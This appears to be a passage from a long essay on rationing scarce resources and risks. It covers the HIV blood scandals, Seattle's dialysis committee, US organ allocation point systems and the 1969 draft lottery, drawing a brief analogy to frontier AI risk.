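
In the most notorious French decision, managers of the national transfusion centre, under Michel Garretta, recognised at a meeting in May 1985 that their batches of concentrate were contaminated but kept distributing them. The state health insurer paid for unheated products until October. In spring 1985 the prime minister's office also asked regulators to hold back an American HIV test while a French competitor caught up, and testing became compulsory only in August.

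The journalist Anne-Marie Casteret published the minutes of the transfusion centre's meeting in 1991. In 1992 a court sentenced Garretta to four years in prison and also convicted other officials. In 1999 a special court tried three former ministers for manslaughter. It acquitted the former prime minister, Laurent Fabius, and the social affairs minister, Georgina Dufoix. It convicted the junior health minister, Edmond Hervé, but did not punish him. Dufoix had earlier called herself responsible but not guilty, and many French people heard this as a refusal to answer for what the government had done.

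Canada's Red Cross made a similar decision. Justice Horace Krever, whose public inquiry reported in 1997, found that the Red Cross had deliberately used up its unheated concentrate before releasing the heated kind, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Krever Report Released*. Officials were also slow to trace patients who might have received infected blood, and Krever thought they cared more about preventing "public questioning" of the system. The Red Cross lost control of the blood supply in 1998.

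| | HIV through clotting factor | HIV through transfusion | All donations tested from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 8,000 | over 12,000 | spring 1985 |
| Britain | about 1,250 | 80 to 100 | October 1985 |
| France | well over 1,000 | several thousand | August 1985 |
| Canada | roughly 700 | several hundred | November 1985 |

Besides HIV, transfusions also gave about 26,800 people in Britain hepatitis C. Doctors had known about the hepatitis risk for decades and accepted it as part of a lifesaving treatment. The Institute of Medicine blames that attitude for the slow response to AIDS, because people used to one infection were not greatly alarmed by reports of another.

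The American victims also got little help from the courts, which had pushed carmakers toward safer designs. In the 1950s and 1960s, 47 states had passed laws that treated blood as a service rather than a product, so patients had to prove negligence to win. The British government did not accept the moral case for full compensation until December 2022. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Additional Report on Compensation* (2025), it then designed its scheme without involving the victims and excluded people who had caught HIV before 1982, which Langstaff called illogical and unjust. By the time of his hearings in May 2025, only 460 of the 2,043 people invited to claim had received any money (Healthcare Management, *Solicitor welcomes Infected Blood Inquiry report recommendations*). In July the compensation authority accepted every recommendation addressed to it (IBCA, 2025).

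### Paying for the last infection

The first HIV tests detected antibodies, which the body takes about three weeks to produce after infection. A donor who gives blood during that time passes the test and infects the patient. Nucleic acid testing detects the virus's genetic material and shortens the gap to around ten days. American blood services introduced it in 1999 and tested samples in small groups to save money.

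In 2004, Susan Stramer and colleagues reported that, among 37 million donations, the new test had found 12 with HIV that the antibody test had missed. They estimated that it prevented about five HIV infections and 56 hepatitis C infections a year. Economists estimated that it cost from about $1.5 million to more than $10 million per quality-adjusted life year, while American health economists usually consider $50,000 to $150,000 reasonable value.

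The gap is nearly as large when blood testing is compared with road safety. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, or about $355,000 per year of life if a typical victim loses 40 years. Even the lowest cost estimate for blood testing is about four times that.

Blood services now put the risk of HIV infection at very roughly one in two million per unit in the United States, and British estimates are below one in ten million. Documented cases are rarer than these estimates imply. Fluid overload and lung injury after transfusion kill far more patients than HIV from transfusions does, but spending to prevent them has always been far lower.

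Some of the extra caution is reasonable, because the QALY figures count only known viruses. Langstaff found that if the British government had funded proper research into heat treatment in the mid-1970s, a heated product would probably have existed by 1980 or 1981. It would have been aimed at hepatitis, but it would also have removed almost all the risk of HIV. The Institute of Medicine wanted officials to count such side benefits whenever they judged a new treatment. This argument supports heating and other methods that kill many kinds of virus, but it gives much less support to nucleic acid testing, which detects only the viruses it was designed to find.

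The response to Zika shows how hard it had become to reject a new safety measure. In 2016 the FDA told American blood services to test every donation for the virus, which is spread by mosquitoes and can damage a fetus. Over about a year they screened more than four million donations and confirmed nine infected ones, at a cost of roughly $5 million per infected donation. The FDA dropped the requirement in 2021, after Zika had almost disappeared from the country.

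### Putting the trade-off back in the open

In 2010 blood services met in Toronto to look for a better way to make these decisions. Their international association, the Alliance of Blood Operators, later published a framework for "risk-based decision-making", which starts from the position that zero risk is unattainable. A blood service that follows it defines the problem and identifies who has a stake in the decision. It then assesses the infection risk, the cost-effectiveness and the effect on supply, consults the people affected, and publishes its decision with reasons.

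The framework is considerably better than what happened in 1983 because it requires the calculation to be written down. But a blood service can follow every step and still choose a test that costs $5 million per QALY, since the framework sets no limit on cost and gives nobody outside the service a vote. The aviation and nuclear agencies that publish a numerical safety goal have gone further.

Rules about gay and bisexual donors show more clearly what an open decision can achieve. In the mid-1980s many countries banned donations from any man who had ever had sex with a man, though the American ban covered only men who had done so since 1977. The ban made sense when no good test existed. But once tests could detect an infection within days, the ban was turning away men in long monogamous relationships while heterosexual donors with several new partners were accepted. Countries first shortened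 the ban to a year and then to three months. In June 2021 Britain replaced it with questions about recent sexual behaviour that every donor answers. France and Canada did the same in 2022, and the FDA followed in May 2023. Under the American rules, anyone who has had a new partner or more than one partner in the past three months, and has had anal sex in that time, must wait three months before donating.

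Blood services and campaigners worked out the British change together, ministers approved it, and the services have monitored donations since. People who take drugs to prevent HIV still have to wait before donating, because the drugs can hide an early infection from the tests. But the reason is public and medical, and people can challenge it as the evidence changes.

### The risk or the secrecy

Experts in the 1980s had reason to accept some risk from concentrate, because bleeding also killed people with haemophilia and concentrate had given many of them ordinary lives. The Institute of Medicine reports that patients as well as doctors were reluctant to go back to the older treatment. A man with severe haemophilia who knew everything known in early 1983 might reasonably have kept using concentrate.

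Some other patients tried to decide differently once they learned of the risk. In October 1983 Morag Chisholm, a doctor in Southampton, told a meeting of British haemophilia directors that patients were refusing commercial concentrate, and asked whether they could have cryoprecipitate at home. Bloom answered that there was no proof against the concentrates, and the directors agreed not to encourage the switch, overruling the patients' own judgement of the risk.

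Some of the failure came from an honest factual mistake. Most experts thought that AIDS appeared within a year or two of infection, so they took the small number of cases to mean a small risk, when thousands of people were already infected but still felt well. Secrecy made the mistake last longer. The CDC's Bruce Evatt wrote to Bloom in March 1983 that the epidemic was growing at "a frightening pace", but Bloom did not tell the directors when they met in May. Galbraith's letter stayed inside the department. If either document had been public, someone would have asked why treatment was continuing unchanged.

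The 1985 decision to use up unheated stock was different because there was no longer any plausible uncertainty to excuse it. Once a heated product was available, patients gained nothing from the unheated concentrate, and the savings went to the transfusion service. Neither Garretta nor the Canadian Red Cross could have justified this to the people injecting it, so requiring them to publish their reasons would probably have stopped them.

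Openness alone would not have ensured that patients were well represented. The National Hemophilia Foundation represented American hemophilia patients, but it took money from the companies that made concentrate, and it played down the risk. People who might need a transfusion after a car crash had no organization to represent them. The Institute of Medicine therefore proposed a blood safety council that would include patients and members of the public as well as regulators and industry.

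Patients had no say in the near-zero standard either. Officials and blood services, influenced by the scandals, adopted nucleic acid testing without asking patients whether they would rather have spent the money on preventing the transfusion injuries that kill more of them.

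## Dialysis and donated organs: committees, Congress and point systems

A blood service can buy another test and make blood safer for every patient, but somebody had to choose who got early dialysis. From 1960 doctors in Seattle could keep people with failed kidneys alive for years, but they could treat only a handful. The United States has since tried three ways of dealing with such shortages. A citizens' committee picked dialysis patients, and then Congress paid for almost everyone's treatment. More funding can't supply enough donated organs, so a national network ranks patients for them by formula.

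### Seven citizens in Seattle

Dialysis machines filter waste out of the blood when the kidneys cannot. Until 1960 doctors used them only for short illnesses, because each session damaged the patient's blood vessels. Then Belding Scribner of the University of Washington and the engineer Wayne Quinton made a plastic tube that stayed in the arm, so a patient could return to the machine every week. *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* (Rettig, 1991) reports that their first patient, Clyde Shields, lived another 11 years.

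In *Life* magazine, Alexander (1962) described what followed. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center planned to take ten patients for a two-year trial. Its doctors were already receiving desperate appeals from colleagues. In their application for a $250,000 grant, they proposed that a board of doctors reject unsuitable patients and a committee of citizens choose among the rest. The county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They served without pay, kept their names secret and knew the patients only by number.

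The doctors gave the committee no guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one said later. On medical advice, the committee first excluded children and anyone over 45. It then excluded everyone from outside Washington State, because the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. These rules raised the remaining candidates' chances from one in 50 to about one in four. For the final choice, the members agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation, including "future potential".

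Alexander reconstructed one meeting, at which the committee had two places for five patients:

- A housewife from Walla Walla, across the state, lost ground because her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.
- A chemist and an accountant had the best education.
- A small businessman with three children was active in his church, which the surgeon took as a sign of character.
- An aircraft worker had six children, and the labor leader argued that a widow with six would find it harder to remarry than a widow with three.

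After an hour and a half the committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman. Alexander remarked that a candidate had a better chance if he had many children, had no money left and fell ill when few others were dying of the same disease. But wealth could decide who was considered at all. Spaeth, a patient who went through the review as a student, learned much later that her family had needed either adequate insurance or $30,000.

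The committee spared doctors from choosing between their own patients. The surgeon told Alexander that he slept better when the committee had decided a case than when he had decided one himself. The committee did much less for the patients, who could not read the reasons for a refusal or appeal it.

The article caused an outcry, and historians of bioethics often treat it as one of the field's starting points. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the legal scholar Jesse Dukeminier criticized the committee's choices as "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie" and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Others argued for choosing patients by chance, which the committee had seriously discussed at its first meeting.

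But the public could attack the committee's reasoning only because its members had described it to a journalist. Most dialysis centers left the choice to doctors, who explained much less. In Britain, where the health service had too few machines, the economist Henry Aaron and the physician William Schwartz found in 1984 that local doctors often told older patients nothing more could be done instead of referring them for dialysis. These doctors were rationing by age without a committee or a published rule, and many of their patients never knew it.

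The Seattle committee had no say in how many dialysis places there were. The banker told Alexander that the country could treat all its kidney patients if Congress or someone else paid for it, but he asked, "where do we stop?"

### Congress pays for nearly everyone

Congress provided the money ten years later. By then about 10,000 Americans were on dialysis, up from fewer than 1,000 in the mid-1960s. Private funds, state programs and federal grants paid for their treatment, but other patients were left to die without it. In September 1972 Senator Vance Hartke told the Senate that more than 8,000 people would die that year because they could not afford a machine or a transplant. He proposed covering them under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65.

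The Senate debated the amendment for about 30 minutes on a Saturday morning and passed it 52 to 3, with 45 senators absent. No committee had held a hearing on it. Two weeks later, negotiators from both houses accepted it after the Senate gave up a drug benefit that the House opposed. The law covered more than 90 percent of the population. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage of End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD)*, it was the first time people could enroll in Medicare because of a specific illness rather than their age.

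Rettig rejects as a myth the popular story that Shep Glazer, a patient, persuaded Congress to cover dialysis by undergoing it in front of a House committee in November 1971. The session lasted perhaps five minutes, and the attending doctor cut it short because Glazer's heart had begun to race dangerously. The members present were thinking about national health insurance in general, and a committee aide recalled that the parent of a child with hemophilia had made a far greater impression.

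#### What it was supposed to cost

Hartke estimated $75 million for the first full year and $250 million a year after four years. His figures came from the National Kidney Foundation, which relied on doctors who expected home dialysis and transplants to become cheaper. The government's actuaries, who had a day to respond, estimated $100 million to $500 million for the first year and warned that the cost would grow to several times that. They were right, but nobody published their range, so the public took Hartke's number as the official one.

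The program actually cost $283 million in its first year and $2.1 billion about twelve years later, when it had 75,000 patients, according to Reason's *Dialyzing for Dollars*. In 2015 it cost $33.9 billion, or 7.1 percent of Medicare's paid claims, according to *Healthcare Expenditures for Persons with ESRD*, from NIDDK, the federal kidney research institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) puts the annual cost to taxpayers at $52 billion. About 558,000 Americans are now on dialysis, according to the American Kidney Fund (2026).

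The estimates were wrong mainly because the estimators misjudged how many patients there would be. They counted only people under 65, the group named in the amendment. Few older people were on dialysis in 1972, but once Medicare was paying, doctors had far less reason to turn them away. Medicare's spending per patient stayed at about $25,000 to $30,000 a year through the 1980s, even as other prices rose. Rettig thinks better estimates might have slowed or stopped the law, although he doubts that governments should make such decisions by forecasts alone.

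#### Why only kidneys

While the amendment was taking shape, Jay Constantine, a Senate aide, asked why Congress should pay for kidney failure and not for long-term cancer treatment. His colleague James Mongan, a physician, answered that kidney failure was the one case where only money stood between a patient and death. He suggested treating the program as a trial run for insurance against all catastrophic illness. Members of Congress expected to pass such insurance within a few years, which made it easier to help one group first.

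The wider insurance never came, and the kidney program's rising cost gave opponents of that insurance an argument. Senator Russell Long, who had backed the amendment, told Rettig in 1990 that the cost of kidney care might be a jolt but would be "nothing compared to all catastrophic." Patients with other fatal diseases were left with whatever insurance they had. Rettig concludes that, in retrospect, this was unfair to them.

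Long also explained why the vote had been so lopsided: "Often you would rather vote for something than explain why you voted against it." Senators knew of particular people who would die without the money, but nobody could name the patients who would lose out because $250 million had gone to kidney patients. This closely fits Calabresi and Bobbitt's account of tragic choices. Congress avoided choosing between kidney patients by putting kidney disease ahead of other diseases, a larger choice that drew much less attention.

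The program ended the selection committees and has lasted for more than fifty years. Economists often trace their old benchmark of $50,000 per QALY to the cost of dialysis, though the origin is uncertain. If they are right, a half-hour debate about something else led to a figure later used to help decide which treatments were good value.

### Organs, which money alone cannot supply

A successful transplant is better than dialysis for most patients and cheaper in the long run. But 97,059 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and surgeons performed 28,378 kidney transplants in 2025, according to the American Kidney Fund. No machine can keep a patient alive for decades without a working heart, lungs or liver, so many patients die waiting for a transplant. Frontier AI is closer to the shortage of these organs than to dialysis, because spending more on safety lowers the risk but cannot eliminate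 it.

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made it a crime to buy or sell an organ for transplant, with a penalty of up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Surgeons had become much better at preventing rejection, and a Virginia doctor, H. Barry Jacobs, had proposed to buy kidneys, including from poor people abroad, and sell them to Americans. The law allows payment for a donor's travel, housing and lost wages.

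The Act also created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for who gets each organ. Committees of transplant doctors, patients and donor families draft the rules, and a board votes on them after public comment. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. Federal regulations require the rules to rest on sound medical judgment and to avoid waste, and they forbid ranking patients by where they live unless the other goals require it.

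#### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Since March 2023 the network has ranked lung patients by adding up points, a method it calls continuous distribution. Under the older rules, a patient just inside a boundary on the map could rank ahead of a much sicker one just outside it. Those rules included a numerical score that weighted urgency twice as heavily as survival after a transplant, but they sorted patients into classes by distance, blood type and age without stating how much each factor counted against the others. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimated the weights those rules implied. The new score gives every factor a stated weight, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists both the original weights and a revised set that took effect on May 7, 2026.

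Two invented patients show how it works. Ruth is 64 and has scarred lungs. She can expect to live 150 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and 1,200 of the next 1,826 days (five years) with one. Daniel is 45 and has emphysema. His figures are 250 days without a transplant and 1,550 with one. Ruth has type O blood and Daniel has type A. A donor whose lungs would suit either of them dies 600 nautical miles from Ruth's hospital and 40 from Daniel's. The two tie on everything else.

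The points for urgency under the original weights are 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24, where *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Ruth's *d* is 150, which gives 25 × (6.66 − 1) / 24, or 5.9 points. Her points for survival after a transplant are 25 × 1,200/1,826, or 16.4. The revised rule lowers the multiplier from 25 to 23.61 in both calculations and raises the maximum for being near the donor from 10 points to 15.

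| | Ruth, original | Daniel, original | Ruth, revised | Daniel, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.9 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.4 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance from donor | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| **Total** | **35.4** | **33.3** | **35.6** | **36.8** |

Ruth would have been first in line for the lungs before May 2026, and Daniel is first now, though their health has not changed.

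Each row contains a choice that medicine cannot settle. Urgency and later survival are each worth up to 25 points, and on those two rows alone Daniel leads Ruth by 23.1 to 22.3. If urgency counted twice as much as survival within the same 50 points, Ruth would lead by 18.8 to 16.6. Doctors can estimate how long each of them will live, but not whether rescuing the sicker patient matters more than gaining more years.

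The shape of the urgency formula is also a choice. A patient whose expected survival drops from 250 days to 150 gains about 4 points, while one whose expected survival drops from 150 to 50 gains nearly 10, so the rule strongly favors people close to death. The survival row counts at most five years, which helps older patients, because a young patient who might gain twenty years gets no more credit than someone who would gain five.

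Ruth gets 5 points for her blood type because people with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from type O donors. The points compensate for this disadvantage and don't depend on how much she would benefit. Children get up to 20 points, nearly as many as an adult about to die gets for urgency. Someone who once donated an organ gets 5 points as a reward for past conduct, which is the part of the score closest to the Seattle committee's interest in character.

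Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, argues that no set of weights could be uniquely correct. Suppose one policy produces more health overall, another does more for those in greatest need, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, the smallest improvement to either would make it the better policy. But giving one more person a device that slightly reduces the risk of nearsightedness would not do that, so the two policies are not equal. Herlitz concludes that reasons about health and need can rule out bad options but cannot always determine which of the rest to choose, and that a society has to commit itself to one by collective decision.

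The lung score will still rank one patient above another because of a tenth of a point. That can be defensible as a way to reach a decision quickly, provided people with authority chose the weights and can be asked to change them. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) also reports early results showing more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list than under the rules the score replaced.

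### How the rules change

Lawsuits forced the network to change how it used geography to allocate organs. For decades, most organs went first to patients near the donor, so a patient in New York had to be much sicker than one in parts of the South to get a liver. In 2017 a young New York woman who needed lungs sued, and within days the network replaced its local boundaries for lungs with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Liver patients sued the next year. The network adopted wider circles for livers, and hospitals in the South and Midwest, which expected to lose organs, sued to stop the change. A federal judge in Atlanta blocked it in May 2019, days after it started, but later let it proceed, and it took effect in February 2020.

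Regions that lose organs may also become less willing to cooperate. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models a shared waiting list and finds that pooling wastes fewer organs, because a kidney with no suitable patient nearby can go to one farther away. But a rule that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with many donors that those regions end up worse off than without pooling. Okada proposes adjusting the priorities so that every region gains something, which would keep regions in the system. Some patients would then have a better chance of a transplant because of where they live, which the New York patients had gone to court to end.

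The dispute over race in kidney allocation began with the formula doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. For years the standard formula raised the result by about 16 percent for Black patients, because studies had found that Black and white patients with the same measured kidney function had different blood test results. Patients start to earn waiting time for a transplant when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A white patient with an estimate of 19 qualified, while a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex had an estimate of 22 and did not. Removing the adjustment makes the estimate slightly less accurate for some people, so choosing a formula also meant choosing who should bear the errors. In 2022 the transplant network barred formulas that used race, and in 2023 it told hospitals to restore lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 Black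 patients had received credit, averaging about two years.

#### Organs given out of order

The most recent dispute is over whether the regional organizations that recover organs follow the rules. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that they had passed over patients at the top of the list in nearly 20 percent of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, several times the rate of a few years earlier. Patients usually never learn that they were skipped. Staff sometimes skip ahead because an organ is deteriorating and hospitals keep declining it, but they may also prefer hospitals they find easy to deal with.

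In October 2025 HRSA linked the rise in out-of-order lung transplants to the 2023 score, which had led staff to call hospitals across a wide area. On November 20 the OPTN board approved the revised weights as an emergency measure, before the public could comment. The board hoped that shorter distances would leave less reason to skip patients. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, said the network's committee of lung specialists had unanimously opposed the change.

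Many comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* ask the board to reverse it. One transplant physician wrote that skipping had already fallen to its earlier level under public scrutiny, so enforcing the existing rules would have been enough. Another commenter said a change that took six months to put into effect was hardly an emergency. Patient groups cited early modeling that predicted more deaths among the sickest patients. OPTN plans a separate analysis of the months of heightened scrutiny before May 2026, which should show how much of the improvement came before the new weights. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

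The government has meanwhile been rebuilding the network. One nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, had run it under contract since 1986, and a 2023 law let HRSA divide the work among several contractors. One of them, the American Institutes for Research, says in *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System to Improve Outcomes* that its task is to modernize the governing body and address concerns about eroding public trust. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has allowed a new federal rule for removing poorly performing recovery organizations to go ahead, and that the rule could cause further turmoil.

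The point system has an advantage over the Seattle committee even in these disputes, because patients could calculate how the new weights would affect them and object specifically. But publishing the weights did not stop the board from overruling its experts and skipping prior comment, and it did not make staff follow the list.

### Paying donors

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a market could shorten the waiting list if payment persuaded enough people to donate, and fewer patients would then need to be ranked. Donating carries a small risk. Fewer than one in 10,000 American donors now dies within three months of the operation, and donors' lifetime risk of kidney failure rises from about 0.1 percent to just under 1 percent.

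Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A patients' association matches donors with recipients, the government pays the donor a fixed sum, and the recipient usually adds a larger one that the two sides negotiate. The Iranian kidney specialist Ahad Ghods reported that the waiting list had disappeared by 1999. Critics reply that many poor and rural patients never reached the list. Ghods also found that 84 percent of a sample of paid donors were poor. In 2001 the urologist Javaad Zargooshi published interviews with 300 people who had sold a kidney, and 85 percent said they would definitely not do it again. His study covered one city at a time when follow-up care was poor, so it is weaker evidence about a better-run program.

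The main American proposal avoids some of these problems. The End Kidney Deaths Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in 2025, would give a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger. Taxpayers would pay, and kidneys would go to patients according to the waiting list, so rich patients could not outbid poor ones. Spreading the payment over five years makes it less tempting to someone who needs cash urgently. In 2016 Philip Held and colleagues estimated that paying living donors $45,000 would end the shortage, prevent 5,000 to 10,000 deaths a year and save taxpayers about $12 billion a year, mostly because transplants cost less than dialysis.

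Their estimate depends heavily on how many people would come forward, and no rich country has tried paying donors. Opponents also object on principle, arguing that poor people would carry most of the surgical risk even if the kidneys went to rich and poor alike, and that a large payment puts pressure on someone with few other options. Supporters answer that society already pays people to do more dangerous jobs, such as logging and fishing, and that poor and Black Americans suffer kidney failure at higher rates and would gain most from a shorter list. Payment might also drive away people who would donate for free. Evidence from blood donation suggests that small rewards don't drive many donors away, but it doesn't show what would happen at $50,000.

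These objections justify caution about the size and form of a payment more clearly than they justify forbidding any trial. The United States already allows one reward for living donors, which is priority if they later need an organ themselves. A limited trial that followed donors for years would provide the evidence that both sides lack. Congress would have to approve it because the 1984 law prohibits it.

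Other ways of increasing the supply also face moral limits. In *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage*, Stein (2026) reports a dispute over new guidelines meant to protect donors during a procedure that keeps blood flowing through their organs while surgeons recover them. Some bioethicists doubt that the guidelines do enough.

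## Conscription: paying, being chosen, and drawing lots

Unlike the organ network, which ranks people for something they need, a military draft picks people for a danger that most of them would avoid. The legislature makes the first-order decision of how many people the state will put at risk, and another method determines who they are.

Suppose a country has two million young men and needs 200,000 of them for a war that will kill 2 percent of those who serve. About 4,000 will die however the army picks them, as long as the men chosen make equally good soldiers. A fair draw gives every man a 1-in-10 chance of serving and a 1-in-500 chance of dying. If the government excuses half of the men for study or skilled work, each of the others has a 1-in-250 chance of dying.

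Since the 1960s the United States has picked its soldiers through local boards, then by lottery, and then by paying volunteers.

### Thousands of local boards

For much of the Vietnam War, the government set draft quotas and volunteers on thousands of local boards chose men to fill them, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *First Military Draft Lottery*. A young man reported to his board at 18. The board could call him up, or defer him if, in effect, it judged that he had a better claim than others to stay at home.

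*How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) summarizes evidence that the boards conscripted high school graduates, poor men and Black men at higher rates than others. They also took more men from big cities, the Northeast and the Pacific coast than from some other parts of the country. The Seattle dialysis committee had similar freedom to judge people's lives, but it was a single committee. With thousands of boards, a man's chance of going to war depended partly on where he lived.

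In March 1967 a presidential commission recommended a draft lottery. President Lyndon Johnson agreed, and told Congress that random selection was "the only method which approaches complete fairness" when more men are equally eligible than the army needs. Congress responded by forbidding him to start a lottery without its specific approval. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reports that opponents objected because they expected a lottery to reduce enlistment and the supply of officers, not because it was random. Presumably they thought many men volunteered only because they feared the draft, and would not volunteer if they drew a safe number. If so, the uncertainty that made the old system hard on young men also helped to fill the army.

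Richard Nixon, who had campaigned for a fairer draft in 1968, persuaded Congress to lift the ban. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *The 1969 Draft Lottery Didn't Solve Nixon's Problems*, Congress changed the law on November 26, 1969, and Nixon ordered a lottery the same day. It took place five days later.

### How the 1969 lottery went wrong

The Selective Service System, the federal agency that runs the draft, wrote each date of the year on a slip of paper and put the slips into 366 capsules. Officials and young people drew the capsules from a glass bowl on live television. The first date drawn, September 14, became number 1, and the last, June 8, became number 366. Each man took the number of his birthday, and the army would call men in that order until it had enough. A second draw, of the letters of the alphabet, ranked men who shared a birthday.

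Earlier American lotteries had shown how hard it is to mix capsules in a bowl. In 1917 the Secretary of War, Newton Baker, opened the first one by promising to preserve "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country." In 1940 officials reused the 1917 bowl, which was too small for 9,000 capsules, so they raised its rim with a plastic collar. They stirred the capsules with a paddle cut from a rafter of Independence Hall, which witnesses said was too short to reach deep into the bowl. Two University of Chicago professors, Walter Bartky and Samuel Stouffer, noticed that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10^41 lotteries. The flaw probably did little harm, because local boards had shuffled the men's registration cards before numbering them, so no recognizable group gained or lost.

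In the 1969 lottery, no earlier shuffle could make up for poor mixing of the capsules. Two officials loaded the capsules into a wooden box one month at a time, starting with January. They used a cardboard divider to push each new month's capsules into those already there, so they mixed the January capsules with others eleven times and the December capsules only once. One of them shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. On the day of the draw, officials poured the capsules into a bowl without stirring them, and most were drawn from near the top.

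In a fair draw each month's dates would average about 183.5. The actual averages, which Fienberg published in 1971, were these:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

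The average lottery number was above 183.5 for every month in the first half of the year and below it for every month in the second half. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) reports a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the year and its lottery number. A man's expected number fell by nearly a quarter of a place for each day later in the year he was born, or by about 80 places between January 1 and December 31. A fair draw would produce a correlation this strong less than once in 10,000 tries.

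The army called men up to number 195 during 1970, according to EBSCO's *Draft lottery (1969)*. That cutoff took in 26 of the 31 December birthdays but only 14 of the 31 in January. A fair draw would have taken in 16 or 17 from each month on average. The bias moved some of the danger from men born early in the year to men born late in it, without changing how many men the army took. The effects could last for decades. Starr cites a 1986 study by Hearst, Newman and Hulley that found a higher suicide rate among men with low numbers than among men with high ones.

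### Random enough for the courts

The White House learned of the problem within two weeks. On December 13 an aide, Laurence Lynn, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the late-year dates, which went into the jar last, were drawn first. Kissinger told Nixon, and Nixon's staff described the president as "disturbed". When statisticians and politicians publicly made the same complaint in January, White House officials denied it.

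Men with low numbers sued. Judge Doyle found "a substantial discrepancy" between the result and a perfect selection, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge May Call for New Lottery*, but the government never repeated the draw. In the leading appeal, *United States v. Kotrlik* (1972), two men argued that officials had not mixed the capsules enough. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the law required a random draw only in the ordinary English sense. It quoted with approval the trial judge, who said that officials had no more chosen the defendant's number than he had chosen his date of birth.

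Lotteries are attractive because they can be impartial, meaning that nobody uses them to favor friends or punish enemies, and because they can give everyone equal chances. The ruling protected only impartiality. The 1969 draw was impartial but did not give equal chances. A Black man in a city with a prejudiced draft board still had good reason to welcome it, though a man born on December 20 could reasonably feel cheated. Impartiality in this narrow sense is a weak standard. Since nobody chooses a surname, the court's reasoning would also have allowed the government to call men in alphabetical order.

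A group of statisticians under John Tukey of Princeton devised the repair. Their main idea was to use two random steps, so that a flaw in either one would matter less. Tukey compared this to two people who each toss a coin and settle a question by whether the coins match. If one of them secretly uses a two-headed penny, the result is still fifty-fifty as long as the other coin is fair. For the draft, one random process would match each date with an arbitrary number from 501 to 866, and another would match those numbers with the numbers 1 to 366. If June 16 was matched with 864, and 864 with 137, men born on June 16 would get number 137.

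Tukey thought a printed table of random digits would work better than any bowl, but he accepted that a public lottery needed a visible draw. The Selective Service adopted the group's approach for the July 1970 lottery. The statistician David Moore called the procedure awful but random. This time, 94 of the 182 lowest numbers went to birth dates in the first half of the year and 88 to dates in the second.

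### Whether to draw lots at all

A lottery can work properly and still be the wrong method. Bond and colleagues argue that a lottery is permissible when there is too little of a good to go round and the relevant reasons fail to settle who gets it. It becomes obligatory when the decision-maker also owes everyone impartial treatment, because any other way of picking could let in prejudice. President Johnson's argument has the same form, except that the good is exemption from danger. He asked Congress to assume that all the available men were "equally qualified and eligible".

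Fumagalli doubts that people's claims are often equal. A man who looks after a disabled parent has a stronger claim to stay at home than a man with no dependents, and a draw with equal odds ignores the difference. Supporters of lotteries sometimes respond by proposing weighted draws, which give people with stronger claims a better chance. They say that if two people's claims to a treatment stand at 51 to 49, the second person deserves a 49 percent chance rather than none. Fumagalli replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, and that nobody has explained how close two claims must be before chance should decide.

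But the draft boards' record supports the other side, since they gave reasons for their choices and still took poor and Black men more often. Fumagalli accepts that some ways of choosing by reasons are worse than a lottery, such as those that use racist criteria. But he thinks decision-makers can often remove such biases, for instance by hiding irrelevant facts such as race from the people who choose. That would work better in a hospital than in the draft, where each board knew the neighborhood it served. The disagreement depends largely on how far one trusts the people weighing the claims, and the draft left that to thousands of volunteer boards working to a quota, whose record gave little reason for trust.

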